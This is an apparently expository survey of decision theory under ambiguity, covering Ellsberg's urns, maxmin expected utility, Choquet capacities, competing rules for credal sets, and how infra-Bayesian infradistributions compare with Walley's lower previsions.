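| BY | 0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 | 66⅔ |

Many subjects prefer R to B and BY to RY, and so does the maxmin agent. These preferences violate Savage's *sure-thing principle*, by which the preference between two acts should not depend on the amount they pay in states where both pay the same. R and B both pay nothing on yellow. If we change the payment on yellow to $100, they become RY and BY, and the preference reverses.

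To see which independence axiom fails, mix R and B with Y, a bet on yellow. Let 0 be the act that pays nothing. Then

$$\tfrac12 R + \tfrac12 Y = \tfrac12 RY + \tfrac12 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12 B + \tfrac12 Y = \tfrac12 BY + \tfrac12 0$$

because, for instance, both sides of the first equation give an even chance of $100 on red or yellow. If full independence held, R ≻ B would imply that the first mixture is better than the second. Certainty independence would then let us remove the constant act 0 from the right-hand sides, leaving RY ≻ BY, which is the opposite of what subjects choose. The step that fails is the mixing with Y, which is not constant. Y hedges B, because the fewer black balls there are, the more yellow ones there must be. It does nothing for R except add ambiguity. The mixture with R has a lower expectation of 16⅔, and the one with B has 33⅓.

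Certainty independence survives because a constant act adds the same amount under every prior, so it cannot change which prior is worst.

These choices do not show how wide the agent's set is. If λ ranges only from 1/3 − t to 1/3 + t, B is worth 33⅓ − 100t and RY is worth 66⅔ − 100t, while R and BY keep their values. Any positive t gives Ellsberg's pattern. Oddly, R and RY tie under the full range, although RY wins whenever R does and also wins when yellow is drawn. The monotonicity axiom permits this because it rules out only a strict preference for R.

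### One number for each event

Schmeidler (1989), in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, explained Ellsberg's choices differently. His agent gives each event a single number, but the numbers for two disjoint events need not sum to the number for their union. Such an assignment v is a *capacity*, which means that it gives 0 to the impossible event and 1 to the certain one, and never gives an event less than it gives any event contained in it.

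To value an act with a capacity, sort the states so that the utilities run from highest to lowest, x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ xₙ. The *Choquet integral* starts from the lowest utility and adds each further step upwards, weighted by the capacity of doing at least that well:

$$x_n + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (x_i - x_{i+1})\, v(\{s_1, \dots, s_i\})$$

Schmeidler's independence axiom applies only to *comonotonic* acts. Two acts are comonotonic if there is no pair of states where one act has a better outcome in the first state and the other has a better outcome in the second. B and Y fail this condition for black and yellow, so the axiom does not apply to the problematic mixture above. According to Gilboa and Schmeidler, Schmeidler's axiom implies certainty independence, which they consider much simpler.

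The two theories agree when the capacity v is *convex*, meaning that v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≥ v(A) + v(B) for all events A and B. The Choquet integral is then the lowest expected utility over the *core* of v, the set of all priors that give every event at least its capacity. In the three-colour urn, the lowest probability of each event defines a convex capacity. An act with utility 90 on black, 60 on red and 30 on yellow has Choquet integral 30 + 30 × v(black) + 30 × v(black or red) = 30 + 0 + 10 = 40. Its expected utility under a prior that gives black probability λ is 40 + 60λ, which has the same minimum of 40, at λ = 0.

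But not every credal set is the core of a capacity. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that the lowest probabilities from an arbitrary set need not form a convex capacity, and that even when they do, its core can be larger than the original set. Suppose an urn holds equal numbers of black and yellow balls, and any proportion of it may be red. A bet that wins $100 on black and loses $100 on yellow has an expected payoff of zero under every permitted prior. The lowest probability is 0 for each single colour and for black or yellow, and ½ for red or black and for red or yellow. These numbers form a convex capacity, but its core also contains a prior with half the balls yellow and none black, so the Choquet integral of the bet is −50. The capacity does not record that black and yellow are equally common, so a hypothesis that compares probabilities in this way needs a credal set.

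### Inferred priors and given information

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem shows that an agent who satisfies their axioms behaves as if it had *some* set C of probability distributions. Wald's statistician starts with a given class Ω of distributions that might be true, and the axioms don't require C to equal Ω or its convex hull. The theorem therefore proves less than Gilboa and Schmeidler claim when they write that their axioms imply Wald's criterion if we read C as the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem.

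Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, treat the two sets separately. They assume that someone tells the agent that the true distribution lies in a set P, and that the agent can rank pairs (P, f) of information and act. It can therefore compare the same bet under different information. With versions of the Gilboa–Schmeidler axioms for each fixed P, the agent values the pair at

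$$\min_{p \in \varphi(P)} E_p[u(f)]$$

where φ turns the information into the set that the agent acts on. Two more axioms tie φ(P) to P. One requires that an agent told a single distribution should care only about the resulting chance of each outcome. The other requires that if f is at least as good as g under every distribution in P taken singly, it is at least as good when the agent knows only P. Together they imply that φ(P) lies inside P, though it may be much smaller.

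Further axioms give an explicit formula. The agent shrinks P towards a central distribution s(P), called its Steiner point:

$$\varphi(P) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\{s(P)\} + \varepsilon P$$

The number ε measures the agent's aversion to imprecision. It is 0 for an expected-utility maximiser and 1 for an agent that considers the worst case over all of P. Gajdos and colleagues note that Ellsberg had already suggested a rule of this form. He described people who act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, "without actually expecting the worst".

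The formula gives one possible source for the interval [0.4, 0.6], which the two-colour urn alone could not explain. If the agent knows only that the proportion of red balls is between 0 and 1, the central point is ½, and ε = 0.2 shrinks the range to [0.4, 0.6]. The same agent facing the three-colour urn would act on values of λ from 4/15 to 2/5, so B would be worth 26⅔ and RY 60. An agent with ε = 1 who has learned that the two-colour urn holds between 40 and 60 red balls would price the bets on that urn identically, so an experimenter can distinguish the two agents only by changing what they know.

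This framework also allows comparisons between agents with different attitudes to risk. Under an additional condition on how the agent treats coin tosses, Gajdos and colleagues show that one agent is more averse to imprecision than another exactly when its selected set φ(P) contains the other's for every P. They reject the simpler idea that an agent averse to imprecision should always prefer a smaller P, because such an agent would prefer knowing for certain that the worst state is true to knowing nothing about the state.

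The selected set of priors can also be larger than the objective set given by the agent's information. In *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors* (Ceron and Vergopoulos, 2020), the agent enlarges the objective set so that its plans remain consistent over time.

### What infra-Bayesianism takes from the theorem

Kosoy and Vinayak Pathak mention this axiomatic work in one sentence of the related-work survey in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, writing that natural axioms on preferences imply the worst-case rule. Their own theorems concern how much reward a learner forgoes and how much computation it needs.

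For crisp beliefs the reference is apt, even if the agent has a prior over several credal sets. Suppose it gives weight ζᵢ to the set κᵢ and averages the lower expectations. Nature can choose separately from each set, so

$$\sum_i \zeta_i \min_{P_i \in \kappa_i} E_{P_i}[f] \;=\; \min_{P_1 \in \kappa_1,\, P_2 \in \kappa_2,\, \dots} E_{\sum_i \zeta_i P_i}[f]$$

The mixtures on the right form a single credal set, so the whole agent is a maxmin agent. But preferences over one draw are not enough to identify the hypotheses behind that set. An agent that gives weight 0.8 to "the draw is fair" and 0.2 to "anything may happen" has the interval [0.4, 0.6] for a single draw, and so does an agent whose only hypothesis is that interval. They may respond differently to a long run of draws, because only the first has weights to revise. The theorem does not cover updating, which Gilboa and Schmeidler treated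 separately in 1993.

The theorem also does not determine how separate draws are related. Gilboa and Schmeidler propose a definition of independence in which the prior may differ from draw to draw. If two draws each have the interval [0.4, 0.6], a $100 bet that the colours match is worth $48, because the worst case is 0.4 for one draw and 0.6 for the other. The same bet was worth $50 when both draws came from one urn with a fixed proportion in that range.

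A larger gap concerns an infra-Bayesian agent's guaranteed lower bounds, which hold because its set contains the true distribution. In the notation of Gajdos and colleagues, this means taking φ(P) = P. If an agent that knows only the even-numbered bits shrank its set with ε = 0.2, it would pay up to 40 cents for a one-dollar bet on an odd-numbered bit, and would be as exploitable as the Bayesian who averages the set. The agent's preferences satisfy the axioms whether or not it shrinks its set, so the axioms can justify taking a minimum over the set but cannot ensure that the set contains the true distribution.

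The axioms do not cover infradistributions in general, because the bonuses in the complete class example break certainty independence. There, a bonus of 50 in the second state put policy P ahead of policy Q, by 60 to 50. If the payoffs are utilities, mixing each policy evenly with an act worth zero halves P's payoffs to 30 and 5, and Q's to 50 and 0. With the same bonus, P is now worth 30 and Q is still 50, so the order reverses. A preference theory for beliefs with such bonuses needs weaker axioms.

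The main infra-Bayesian texts do not axiomatise preferences. The closest they come is the complete class theorem and the unproved conjecture about rankings of policies. Diffractor and Vanessa present the theory as a remedy for misspecified priors, and *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* motivates it with a thought experiment about Dutch-booking Bayesians (selling them bets that are sure to lose money). In her thesis, Kosoy proves bounds on regret, measured against the reward that the true credal sets guarantee. These arguments are about how well the agent performs, and they would matter even to someone who found uncertainty aversion unappealing.

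Infra-Bayesian researchers have also considered a justification based on *learnability*. A decision rule makes a class of hypotheses learnable if an agent that follows the rule without knowing which hypothesis is true can get arbitrarily close to the best achievable value under each one, as it gives more weight to the distant future. The worst-case rule makes some natural classes learnable. So does a weighted average of the worst and best expectations, such as the one with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 used by the agent above. Rules that treat nature as a helper also seem to do so. It is an open problem whether any other continuous rule does. If none does, learnability would rule out many alternatives on grounds that axiomatic decision theory has apparently never used, but choosing the worst case over the weighted averages would still require a separate argument.

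## Is the worst case the right way to use a set of probabilities?

An agent can hold a credal set without judging acts by their worst case. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have proposed several other rules, and these lead to different choices even with only three acts and two states.

### Three acts and seven rules

Suppose the agent's credal set allows the probability p of state s₁ to be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. Act f yields utility 1 in s₁ and 0 in s₂. Act g yields 0.4 in both states. Act h yields 0 in s₁ and 0.8 in s₂.

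| Act | Expected payoff | Lowest | Highest | Average of lowest and highest | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | p | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| g | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| h | 0.8(1 − p) | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

A maxmin agent picks g, but no agent with a single prior would, because f is better than g whenever p is above 0.4 and h is better whenever p is below 0.5. Even at p = 4/9, where f and h are equally good, each has an expected payoff of about 0.444, which is more than g's.

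This is why the philosopher Isaac Levi rejects g. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999), he calls an option *E-admissible* if it maximises expected utility under at least one distribution in the credal set, and he holds that a rational agent chooses only E-admissible options. Here only f and h are E-admissible. For Levi, choosing g is like judging a proposition true after ruling it out.

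Peter Walley's rule, *maximality*, is more permissive. It excludes an option only if some single alternative has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. Neither f nor h has a higher expected utility than g over the whole range, so g is allowed, as are f and h.

The economist Truman Bewley used the same comparison as a theory of preference. Under his *unanimity rule*, the agent prefers one act to another only if it has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set, and otherwise has no preference between them. Bewley also assumed that the agent keeps what it has unless it prefers an alternative. In the example, no two acts are comparable, so an agent that starts with h keeps it.

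Leonid Hurwicz's rule, which matched a maxmin agent's behavior on the unknown urn, values each act by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utilities. With equal weights, f is worth 0.5 and the other two acts are worth 0.4 each. An agent using this rule switches to g only if it puts more than three quarters of the weight on the lowest expected utility.

*Minimax regret*, which Savage proposed in 1951, compares each act with the best one available. At each p, an act's shortfall is the highest expected payoff of any act minus its own. The agent chooses the act whose largest shortfall is smallest. This is f, whose largest shortfall is 0.26, at p = 0.3, where h has the highest expected payoff. The choice changes if the agent compares payoffs state by state instead. Its regret is then 0.8 in s₂ for f, 0.6 in s₁ and 0.4 in s₂ for g, and 1 in s₁ for h. The highest expected regrets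 over the credal set are 0.56 for f, 0.54 for g and 0.70 for h, so the agent picks g.

The *smooth ambiguity model*, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005, requires more than a credal set. The agent also needs a weight μᵢ for each distribution Pᵢ it considers, and it values an act a at

$$\sum_i \mu_i\, \psi\big(E_{P_i}[u(a)]\big)$$

where ψ is an increasing function. If ψ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. If ψ curves downwards, the agent dislikes acts whose expected utility varies from one distribution to another. Suppose the agent gives p = 0.3 and p = 0.7 half the weight each. With ψ(x) = √x, it values f like a certain payoff of 0.48 and picks it. With the more sharply curved ψ(x) = −1/x², f is only as good as a certain 0.39, so the agent picks g. Increasing the curvature further brings the model as close as we like to the worst case over the distributions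 with positive weight.

### Mixing f and h

Much of the disagreement about g disappears if the agent can randomise and nature moves first. An agent that chooses f with probability 4/9 and h with probability 5/9 has an expected payoff of 4/9 in either state, which is more than g gives. A maxmin agent therefore prefers this mixture to g, and g is no longer maximal either. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) has a similar case, with a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7. The maxmin choice among the six options is a guaranteed payoff of 2.35, but a mixture of two others has an expected payoff of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands.

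In general, E-admissibility and maximality coincide when the agent can choose any mixture of its options. Walley thought it reasonable to assume that all mixtures are available. Levi considered such cases exceptional and pointed out that if all mixtures were always available, nobody could face a choice between just two options. Infra-Bayesian agents usually have deterministic policies, so they take g unless their hypothesis includes a suitable coin that is independent of the state. If nature can see the coin land, the mixture of f and h is worth only 0.27.

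E-admissibility also has an awkward consequence. Levi allows an agent to choose among E-admissible options by their lower expectations, and by that rule it picks f over h. If h is then withdrawn, g becomes E-admissible, because it is better than f when p is below 0.4, and the agent switches from f to g even though it had already rejected h. A maxmin agent never switches in this way, because the value it gives an act does not depend on what else is available. Levi accepts such switches as a result of having probabilities too indeterminate to rank the options. He is more troubled by rules that ignore how much the options pay. If g paid 0.45, it would be the best act at p = 4/9 and he would permit it, whereas maximality permits g at either payoff.

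### Is the rule too pessimistic?

The usual complaint about maxmin expected utility is that it ignores good prospects. Act f has a higher expected payoff than g over three quarters of the range of p, yet the maxmin agent considers only the lower end. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, the agent would prefer a certain payoff of 0.01 to either f or h.

One reply is that the agent can use a smaller set, though an infra-Bayesian agent that does so puts its guarantees at risk.

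A maxmin agent also doesn't *expect* the worst. The worst value of p for f is 0.3, but an agent that believed p was 0.3 would choose h. The worst value for h is 0.7, and an agent that believed that would choose f. The maxmin agent chooses g because it has neither belief. Levi makes a related point about his own use of lower expectations, which he says expresses the agent's values rather than a more pessimistic opinion about the world.

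A harder problem arises when choices come in sequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example from Adam Elga, in which someone offers the agent two bets on a coin of unknown bias, one after the other. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, while bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Each bet has a lower expectation of −10, so a maxmin agent that considers them separately refuses both, even though taking both guarantees a gain of 5.

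Walley had a similar worry, and Levi replied that an agent that expects both offers should consider them together. This works for Elga's bets, because once the agent has accepted A, accepting B as well guarantees it 5, so it will carry out the plan. But it does not work when the agent fails to foresee the second offer, or when the bets do not hedge each other. Suppose the agent chooses between f and g a hundred times, and p can take a different value between 0.3 and 0.7 each time. Always taking f guarantees an expected total of only 30, while always taking g guarantees 40, so the agent is just as cautious when it considers all the choices together as when it considers each one separately.

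### Where should the set end?

A maxmin agent's choice can also depend on an endpoint it has little basis for setting. The agent picks g if the range of p starts at 0.39, but f if it starts at 0.41. Evidence that p is probably near the middle of the range makes no difference unless it moves an endpoint.

Any rule that selects a single act has thresholds like this, including the Bayesian rule, under which the agent switches from h to f as p passes 4/9. Troffaes uses such switches to argue against picking one distribution arbitrarily from a range. Small errors in the boundary also cause only small losses. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, moving an endpoint by δ changes the lower expectation of each act by at most δ. The lower expectation of the act the agent picks is therefore within 2δ of the best available, when both are calculated with the correct endpoint.

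Small differences can matter much more once the agent starts to learn. Suppose it applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in its set, and initially allows a hypothesis H to have any probability from 0 to 1. Updating never changes a probability of 0 or 1, so the range stays at 0 to 1 unless the evidence proves H or rules it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this *belief inertia*. If the range instead starts as 0.01 to 0.99, ten independent observations that are each twice as likely if H is true as if it is false raise the lower end to about 0.91.

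Walley did not see this as a serious problem. He thought that complete ignorance was a trivial state from which nobody should expect useful conclusions, and that sets slightly smaller than the full range could give reasonable ones. An infra-Bayesian agent with a prior over several credal sets can also learn by changing the weights of the sets. Neither answer determines whether the lower end should start at 0.01 or 0.001, and if it starts at 0.001, the same ten observations raise it only to about 0.51.

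### Planning, information and sunk costs

In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that anyone who considers Ellsberg's choices rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd. Their argument concerns what happens when ambiguity-averse agents receive information. They had circulated it a year earlier as *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008).

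The earlier urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. In advance, a maxmin agent values a $100 bet on "black or yellow" at 66⅔ and one on "red or yellow" at 33⅓, so it plans to take the first. Suppose the agent wins on yellow either way and learns whether the ball is yellow before choosing between red and black. If the ball is not yellow, Bayes' rule puts the probability of red between 1/3 and 1, and that of black between 0 and 2/3. The agent now values a bet on red at 33⅓ and one on black at 0, so it chooses red and ends up with "red or yellow" instead of the bet it planned to take.

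Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider what agents might do about this conflict:

- An agent that does not foresee its change of mind may pay a dollar for the chance to carry out its plan. It then ends up with "red or yellow" minus a dollar, even if it could have had "red or yellow" for free.
- An agent that foresees the change will pay up to $33 not to hear whether the ball is yellow.
- An agent that sticks to its plan lets money it has already spent affect its choice. Suppose it can pay a fee to raise the prize for yellow from nothing to $100. If the fee is below $33, it pays, and then bets on black on learning that the ball is not yellow. If the fee is higher, it doesn't pay, and bets on red after the same news.

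Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that a set of priors is not a belief in the ordinary sense, because beliefs should change only in response to facts.

In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Siniscalchi (2009) replies that these are the known drawbacks of a trade-off. *Consequentialism* means that a choice depends only on what can still happen. An agent with Ellsberg's preferences cannot always have both consequentialism and dynamic consistency, so a theory that keeps both has to restrict the kinds of ambiguity it allows. Siniscalchi agrees that it is irrational not to foresee one's own change of mind, but he defends the agent that pays to avoid information, arguing that it is paying for commitment. If it could bind itself in advance to bet on black, it would not mind learning whether the ball is yellow.

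He also changes the example so that information is useful. The uninformed agent must now choose between "red or yellow", worth 33⅓, and black alone, worth nothing. The informed agent can bet on yellow if the ball is yellow, and on red or black if it is not. If the agent can commit to a plan, the information raises the value of its best plan to 66⅔. If it can't, it will bet on red whenever the ball is not yellow, and it gains nothing from the information.

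Siniscalchi is less comfortable defending the agent that sticks to its plan. He points out that the sunk cost is a distraction, since the agent would bet differently in the two cases even if the fee were zero. But he dislikes the implication that an agent can find the same event ambiguous or unambiguous depending on a payoff it has already missed, and he would rather give up dynamic consistency.

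Kosoy and Appel made the opposite choice. An infra-Bayesian agent that planned to hold "black or yellow" still bets on black when it learns that the ball is not yellow, because of the extra data in its beliefs. If yellow had paid nothing, it would bet on red after the same news. The agent avoids paying to stay ignorant and wasting the dollar, but it is open to the sunk-cost objection. An infra-Bayesian can answer that the agent is carrying out the policy with the best guarantee, but must then accept that forgone payoffs matter.

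Siniscalchi also argues that if people keep their preferences after careful reflection, theorists who call them irrational are only expressing their own tastes. This argument defends Ellsberg's subjects well, but it gives little guidance to someone still deciding which rule to adopt. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that caution is sensible when someone better informed may act against the agent, although they would model that as a game. That concession covers the part of Kosoy and Appel's case that involves an environment able to compute the agent's bets, but it does not cover an environment that is indifferent to the agent and merely too complicated for it to predict.

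### Doing better than the worst case

A different answer to the charge of pessimism appears in Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. Their agent makes T decisions in a row. Each time, it chooses an action a, makes an observation o and receives a reward r(a, o) between 0 and 1. It starts with a class of models, each of which assigns a credal set M(a) of possible observations to every action. Nature can pick a different distribution from M(a) each time, and can take everything that has happened so far into account. The reward per round that a model M guarantees is

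$$V(M) = \max_a \min_{\mu \in M(a)} E_{o \sim \mu}[r(a,o)]$$

Appel and Kosoy define an algorithm's regret on M as the largest amount by which its expected total reward can fall short of T × V(M) across the environments M allows. This is maximin regret, which differs from Savage's minimax regret because it compares the algorithm's reward with what the agent could have guaranteed rather than with the reward of the best act for the true distribution.

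Several models can be true of an environment at once. If an algorithm's regret is at most R on every model in the class, its average expected reward is at least V(M) − R/T for every true model M, and therefore at least the highest V(M) among the true models, minus R/T. If R grows more slowly than T, the agent eventually earns about as much as the most favourable true model guarantees.

We can see the effect by repeating the choice among f, g and h. Suppose that p is between 0.3 and 0.7 in one model, and between 0.6 and 0.7 in another. Under the broad model, the best guarantee is 0.4 a round, from g. Mixing f and h does not help, because nature can pick a different p for each action. Under the narrow model, the best guarantee is 0.6, from f. If p is in fact always 0.65, both models are true, and an algorithm with low regret on both must average nearly 0.6 or more. Adding a third model in which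 p is exactly 0.65 would raise the 0.6 to 0.65. So although the agent assumes the worst within each model, its long-run guarantee comes from the true model with the highest guaranteed payoff.

The same set-up gives a reason to measure performance against the worst case. If nature always uses p = 0.3 for f and p = 0.7 for h, no algorithm can average more than 0.4, so none can guarantee the 0.5 that Hurwicz's equal-weight rule assigns to f. Researchers studying learning in adversarial environments usually compare an algorithm with the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy reject that standard because, in some sequential problems where nature chooses the transitions, the shortfall that no algorithm can avoid grows exponentially with episode length.

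The strength of this answer to the pessimism objection depends on the class of models. If the class contains only the broad model, an agent that takes g forever has zero regret, even though f would earn 0.25 more per round when p is 0.65. Adding narrower models can help, but a larger class may be harder to learn. A narrow model's guarantee also holds only if the model is true in every round. If p can drop to 0.55 even once, the model that puts p between 0.6 and 0.7 is false, and its guarantee of 0.6 no longer applies.

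The reply also assumes that the agent chooses repeatedly. In this framework, each action has the same credal set in every round, so a bad choice today cannot reduce what the agent could guarantee itself tomorrow, and the agent can experiment without lasting harm. An agent whose first mistake might be permanent cannot rely on this. A bound on average reward over many rounds also doesn't help an agent that chooses among f, g and h only once. If it chooses g, Levi's objection that no distribution in its credal set makes g the best act still applies.

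## How do infradistributions differ from Walley's lower previsions?

Walley's theory starts with the prices at which an agent would buy gambles. These prices represent the agent's beliefs, and we can use them to calculate a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. The page *infra-Bayesianism* on nLab, a collaborative mathematics wiki, describes infradistributions as a generalisation of credal sets. Infradistributions are more general in that they can attach bonuses to distributions, but when there are infinitely many outcomes, Walley's theory also covers beliefs that no infradistribution can represent.

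### Beliefs as buying prices

A *gamble* is a bounded function that assigns each possible outcome a gain or loss for the agent, measured in utility. Its *lower prevision*, L(X), is the highest price the agent would pay for gamble X (strictly, the least upper bound of those prices). Its *upper prevision* is the lowest price at which the agent would sell X. Selling X for some price is the same as buying −X for minus that price, so the upper prevision is −L(−X) and the theory needs only lower previsions.

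Bruno de Finetti required an agent to name a single fair price for each gamble, at which it would either buy or sell. Wheeler's *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* credits C. A. B. Smith (1961) and Peter Williams (1975) with letting the buying and selling prices differ. The agent need not trade at prices between the two.

Suppose exactly one of the outcomes A, B and C will occur, and the agent would pay up to 0.4 for a bet that pays 1 if A occurs, and the same for bets on B and C. If it buys all three bets for 1.2, exactly one pays, so it loses 0.2 whatever happens. The agent's prices *avoid sure loss* if no combination of purchases at those prices guarantees a loss.

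Now suppose the agent would pay 0.3 for the bet on A, 0.4 for the bet on B, and 0.6 for a bet on "A or B". It can't suffer a sure loss, but something is still wrong. The separate bets on A and B together pay exactly what the bet on "A or B" pays, and the agent would give 0.7 for the pair. Prices are *coherent* if they avoid sure loss and none of them is lower than the others imply. De Cooman, in *A gentle introduction to imprecise probability models and their behavioural interpretation*, states both requirements as one inequality, which must hold for any priced gambles X₀, …, Xₙ and any nonnegative numbers λ₀, …, λₙ:

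$$\sup_\omega \Big[\sum_{k=1}^n \lambda_k\big(X_k(\omega) - L(X_k)\big) - \lambda_0\big(X_0(\omega) - L(X_0)\big)\Big] \ge 0$$

With λ₀ = 0, this is the condition for avoiding sure loss. In the example, let X₀ be the bet on "A or B" and set every λ to 1. The bracket is then −0.1 in every outcome, so the prices are incoherent. The agent's other prices commit it to paying more than 0.6 for "A or B", but nobody can exploit this, because the agent has not offered to *sell* that bet for 0.6.

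### From a few prices to a credal set

If the agent has priced only the bets on A and B, the *natural extension* supplies the lowest coherent price for every other gamble. The price of X is the highest α for which some nonnegative λs satisfy

$$X(\omega) - \alpha \;\ge\; \sum_k \lambda_k\big(X_k(\omega) - L(X_k)\big) \quad \text{in every outcome } \omega$$

The agent should pay α for X if the purchase is at least as good as some package of bets that it already accepts. If A and B exclude each other, prices of 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B give "A or B" a price of 0.7. A gamble that pays 10 on A, 20 on B and 50 on C is at least as good as a certain 10 plus ten bets on B at 0.4 each, so its price is 10 + 4 = 14. De Cooman works out the case where A and B could both happen, neither could, or either could happen alone, and the price of "A or B" is then only the larger of the two prices, 0.4.

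The *lower envelope theorem* connects prices with distributions. Consider all the distributions under which every priced gamble has an expected value at least as high as its price. The prices avoid sure loss exactly when there is at least one such distribution. They are coherent exactly when each price equals the lowest expected value over the whole set, and the natural extension gives every other gamble its lowest expected value over that set. Prices of 0.4 for A, B and C leave the set empty, because the three probabilities would add up to at least 1.2. Prices of 0.3 and 0.4 for A and B give a triangle of distributions with these corners:

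| Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Expected payoff of "A or B" | Expected payoff of (10, 20, 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 17 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 26 |

Suppose the agent has priced a whole linear space of gambles, which means that it has also priced every sum and every multiple of the gambles it has priced. Coherence then reduces to three axioms, which Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, states as follows:

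- **Bounds.** L(X) is at least the lowest payoff of X.
- **Scaling.** L(cX) = cL(X) for every c > 0.
- **Superadditivity.** L(X + Y) ≥ L(X) + L(Y).

The value that Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent gives to a list of utilities has these properties. It is also monotone, and it rises by c when every utility rises by c, but both of these follow from Walley's axioms. For example, if X pays at least as much as Y in every outcome, then X − Y never pays less than zero, so L(X) ≥ L(Y) + L(X − Y) ≥ L(Y). A coherent lower prevision on all gambles is therefore the same mathematical function as a maxmin agent's valuation, although Walley treats it as a price and Gilboa and Schmeidler use it to rank acts.

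Lower probabilities can leave out information, as with the urn that held equal numbers of black and yellow balls, so Walley assigns lower previsions to gambles and not just lower probabilities to events. In one of his examples, a fair coin is tossed twice, but the second result may depend on the first in any way. The expected number of heads is exactly 1, because each toss has a ½ chance of heads. The lower probability of at least one head is only ½, since the second toss might always copy the first, and that of two heads is 0, since the second might always do the opposite. The Choquet integral adds these two lower probabilities, so it values the number of heads at only ½. Infradistributions avoid this problem because Kosoy and Appel also define beliefs by the values they give to functions.

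### Gambles on the boundary

By 1999 Walley thought that *sets of desirable gambles* might be a better foundation than prices. Such a set contains the gambles that the agent would accept for nothing. It is coherent if it meets four conditions:

1. It contains every gamble that can win and cannot lose.
2. It contains no gamble that can lose and cannot win.
3. It contains every positive multiple of its members.
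4. It contains every sum of its members.

The lower prevision of X is then the least upper bound of the prices c for which X − c is in the set.

A set of desirable gambles can record choices that lower previsions don't determine. For the two dependent tosses, suppose a gamble wins 2 on two heads, loses 1 on two tails, and otherwise pays nothing. Its expected value is ½ if the second toss copies the first and 0 if it does the opposite, so its lower prevision is 0. One agent might accept this gamble for nothing and another might refuse it, even though both have the same credal set. Walley shows that this difference matters when an agent learns that an event with a lower probability of zero has occurred. Infradistributions can't record the difference either, because they too give each function just one number. To avoid some of Walley's criticisms, *Probability Filters and Desirable Gambles*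 (2026) replaces the credal set with a collection of constraints on probabilities.

### Building an infradistribution

Kosoy and Appel's 2020 definition starts from a compact metric space of outcomes and the continuous functions f on it with values between 0 and 1. An *a-measure* (short for affine measure) is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution and λ and b are nonnegative numbers. It values f at λE_μ[f] + b. A set B of a-measures values f at the lowest of these numbers:

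$$E(f) = \inf_{(\lambda\mu,\, b) \in B} \big(\lambda E_\mu[f] + b\big)$$

Many different sets give every function the same value, and Kosoy and Appel wanted one standard set for each belief. For credal sets, the closed convex hull is enough. With bonuses there is more redundancy. Take the corner (0.6, 0.4, 0) from the table, with b = 0. Adding the same distribution with b = 0.1 changes no value, because it is never the lowest. Nor does adding the distribution (0.9, 0.1, 0) with b = 0.3. Its value exceeds the original one by

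$$0.3 f(A) - 0.3 f(B) + 0.3$$

which is never negative, because f(B) is at most 1. With b = 0.2 it would matter, because it would value a bet on B at 0.3 instead of 0.4.

The difference between the two a-measures, (0.3, −0.3, 0) with b = 0.3, is not an a-measure, because it has negative weight on B. Kosoy and Appel call it an *sa-measure* (signed affine measure), a pair (m, b) in which m may be negative in places but b is at least as large as the total negative weight. That condition ensures that m(f) + b is never negative, where m(f) is the integral of f against m. The definition needs sa-measures to describe everything that we can add to a set without changing its values.

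The construction then goes as follows:

1. Take a nonempty set of sa-measures and form its closed convex hull.
2. Add every possible sa-measure to every member. This is the *upper completion*. It produces the largest set with the same values, so two completed sets are equal exactly when they give every function the same value.
3. Find the *minimal points*, which are the members that we cannot write as another member plus a nonzero sa-measure. The values depend only on these points. Require all of them to be a-measures.
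4. Require E(f) to be uniformly continuous in f, so that a small enough change in f always makes only a small change in its value.
5. Normalise the set so that E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1, where 0 and 1 are the constant functions. To do this, subtract the old E(0) from every b, then divide every pair by the old E(1) − E(0).

For example, a single a-measure with λ = 0.5 and b = 0.2 assigns the value 0.2 to the constant 0 and 0.7 to the constant 1. Normalising it gives λ = 1 and b = 0, which is an ordinary probability distribution. Normalisation fails only if E(0) = E(1), in which case nothing the agent does affects its worst-case value.

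The result is an *infradistribution*, which is an infinite set even for a simple belief. A program doesn't need to store all of it. The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* keeps only the minimal points that are not mixtures of others. For the belief about A, B and C, these points are the three corners in the table.

### The duality theorem

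Kosoy and Appel proved that infradistributions correspond one to one with the functionals E that have the following properties:

- **Concavity.** E(pf + (1 − p)g) ≥ pE(f) + (1 − p)E(g) for p between 0 and 1.
- **Monotonicity.** If f is at least g in every outcome, then E(f) ≥ E(g).
- **Uniform continuity.**
- **Normalisation.** E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1.

If the minimal points share an upper bound on λ, E is also *Lipschitz*, meaning that changing f by at most δ changes E(f) by at most a fixed multiple of δ.

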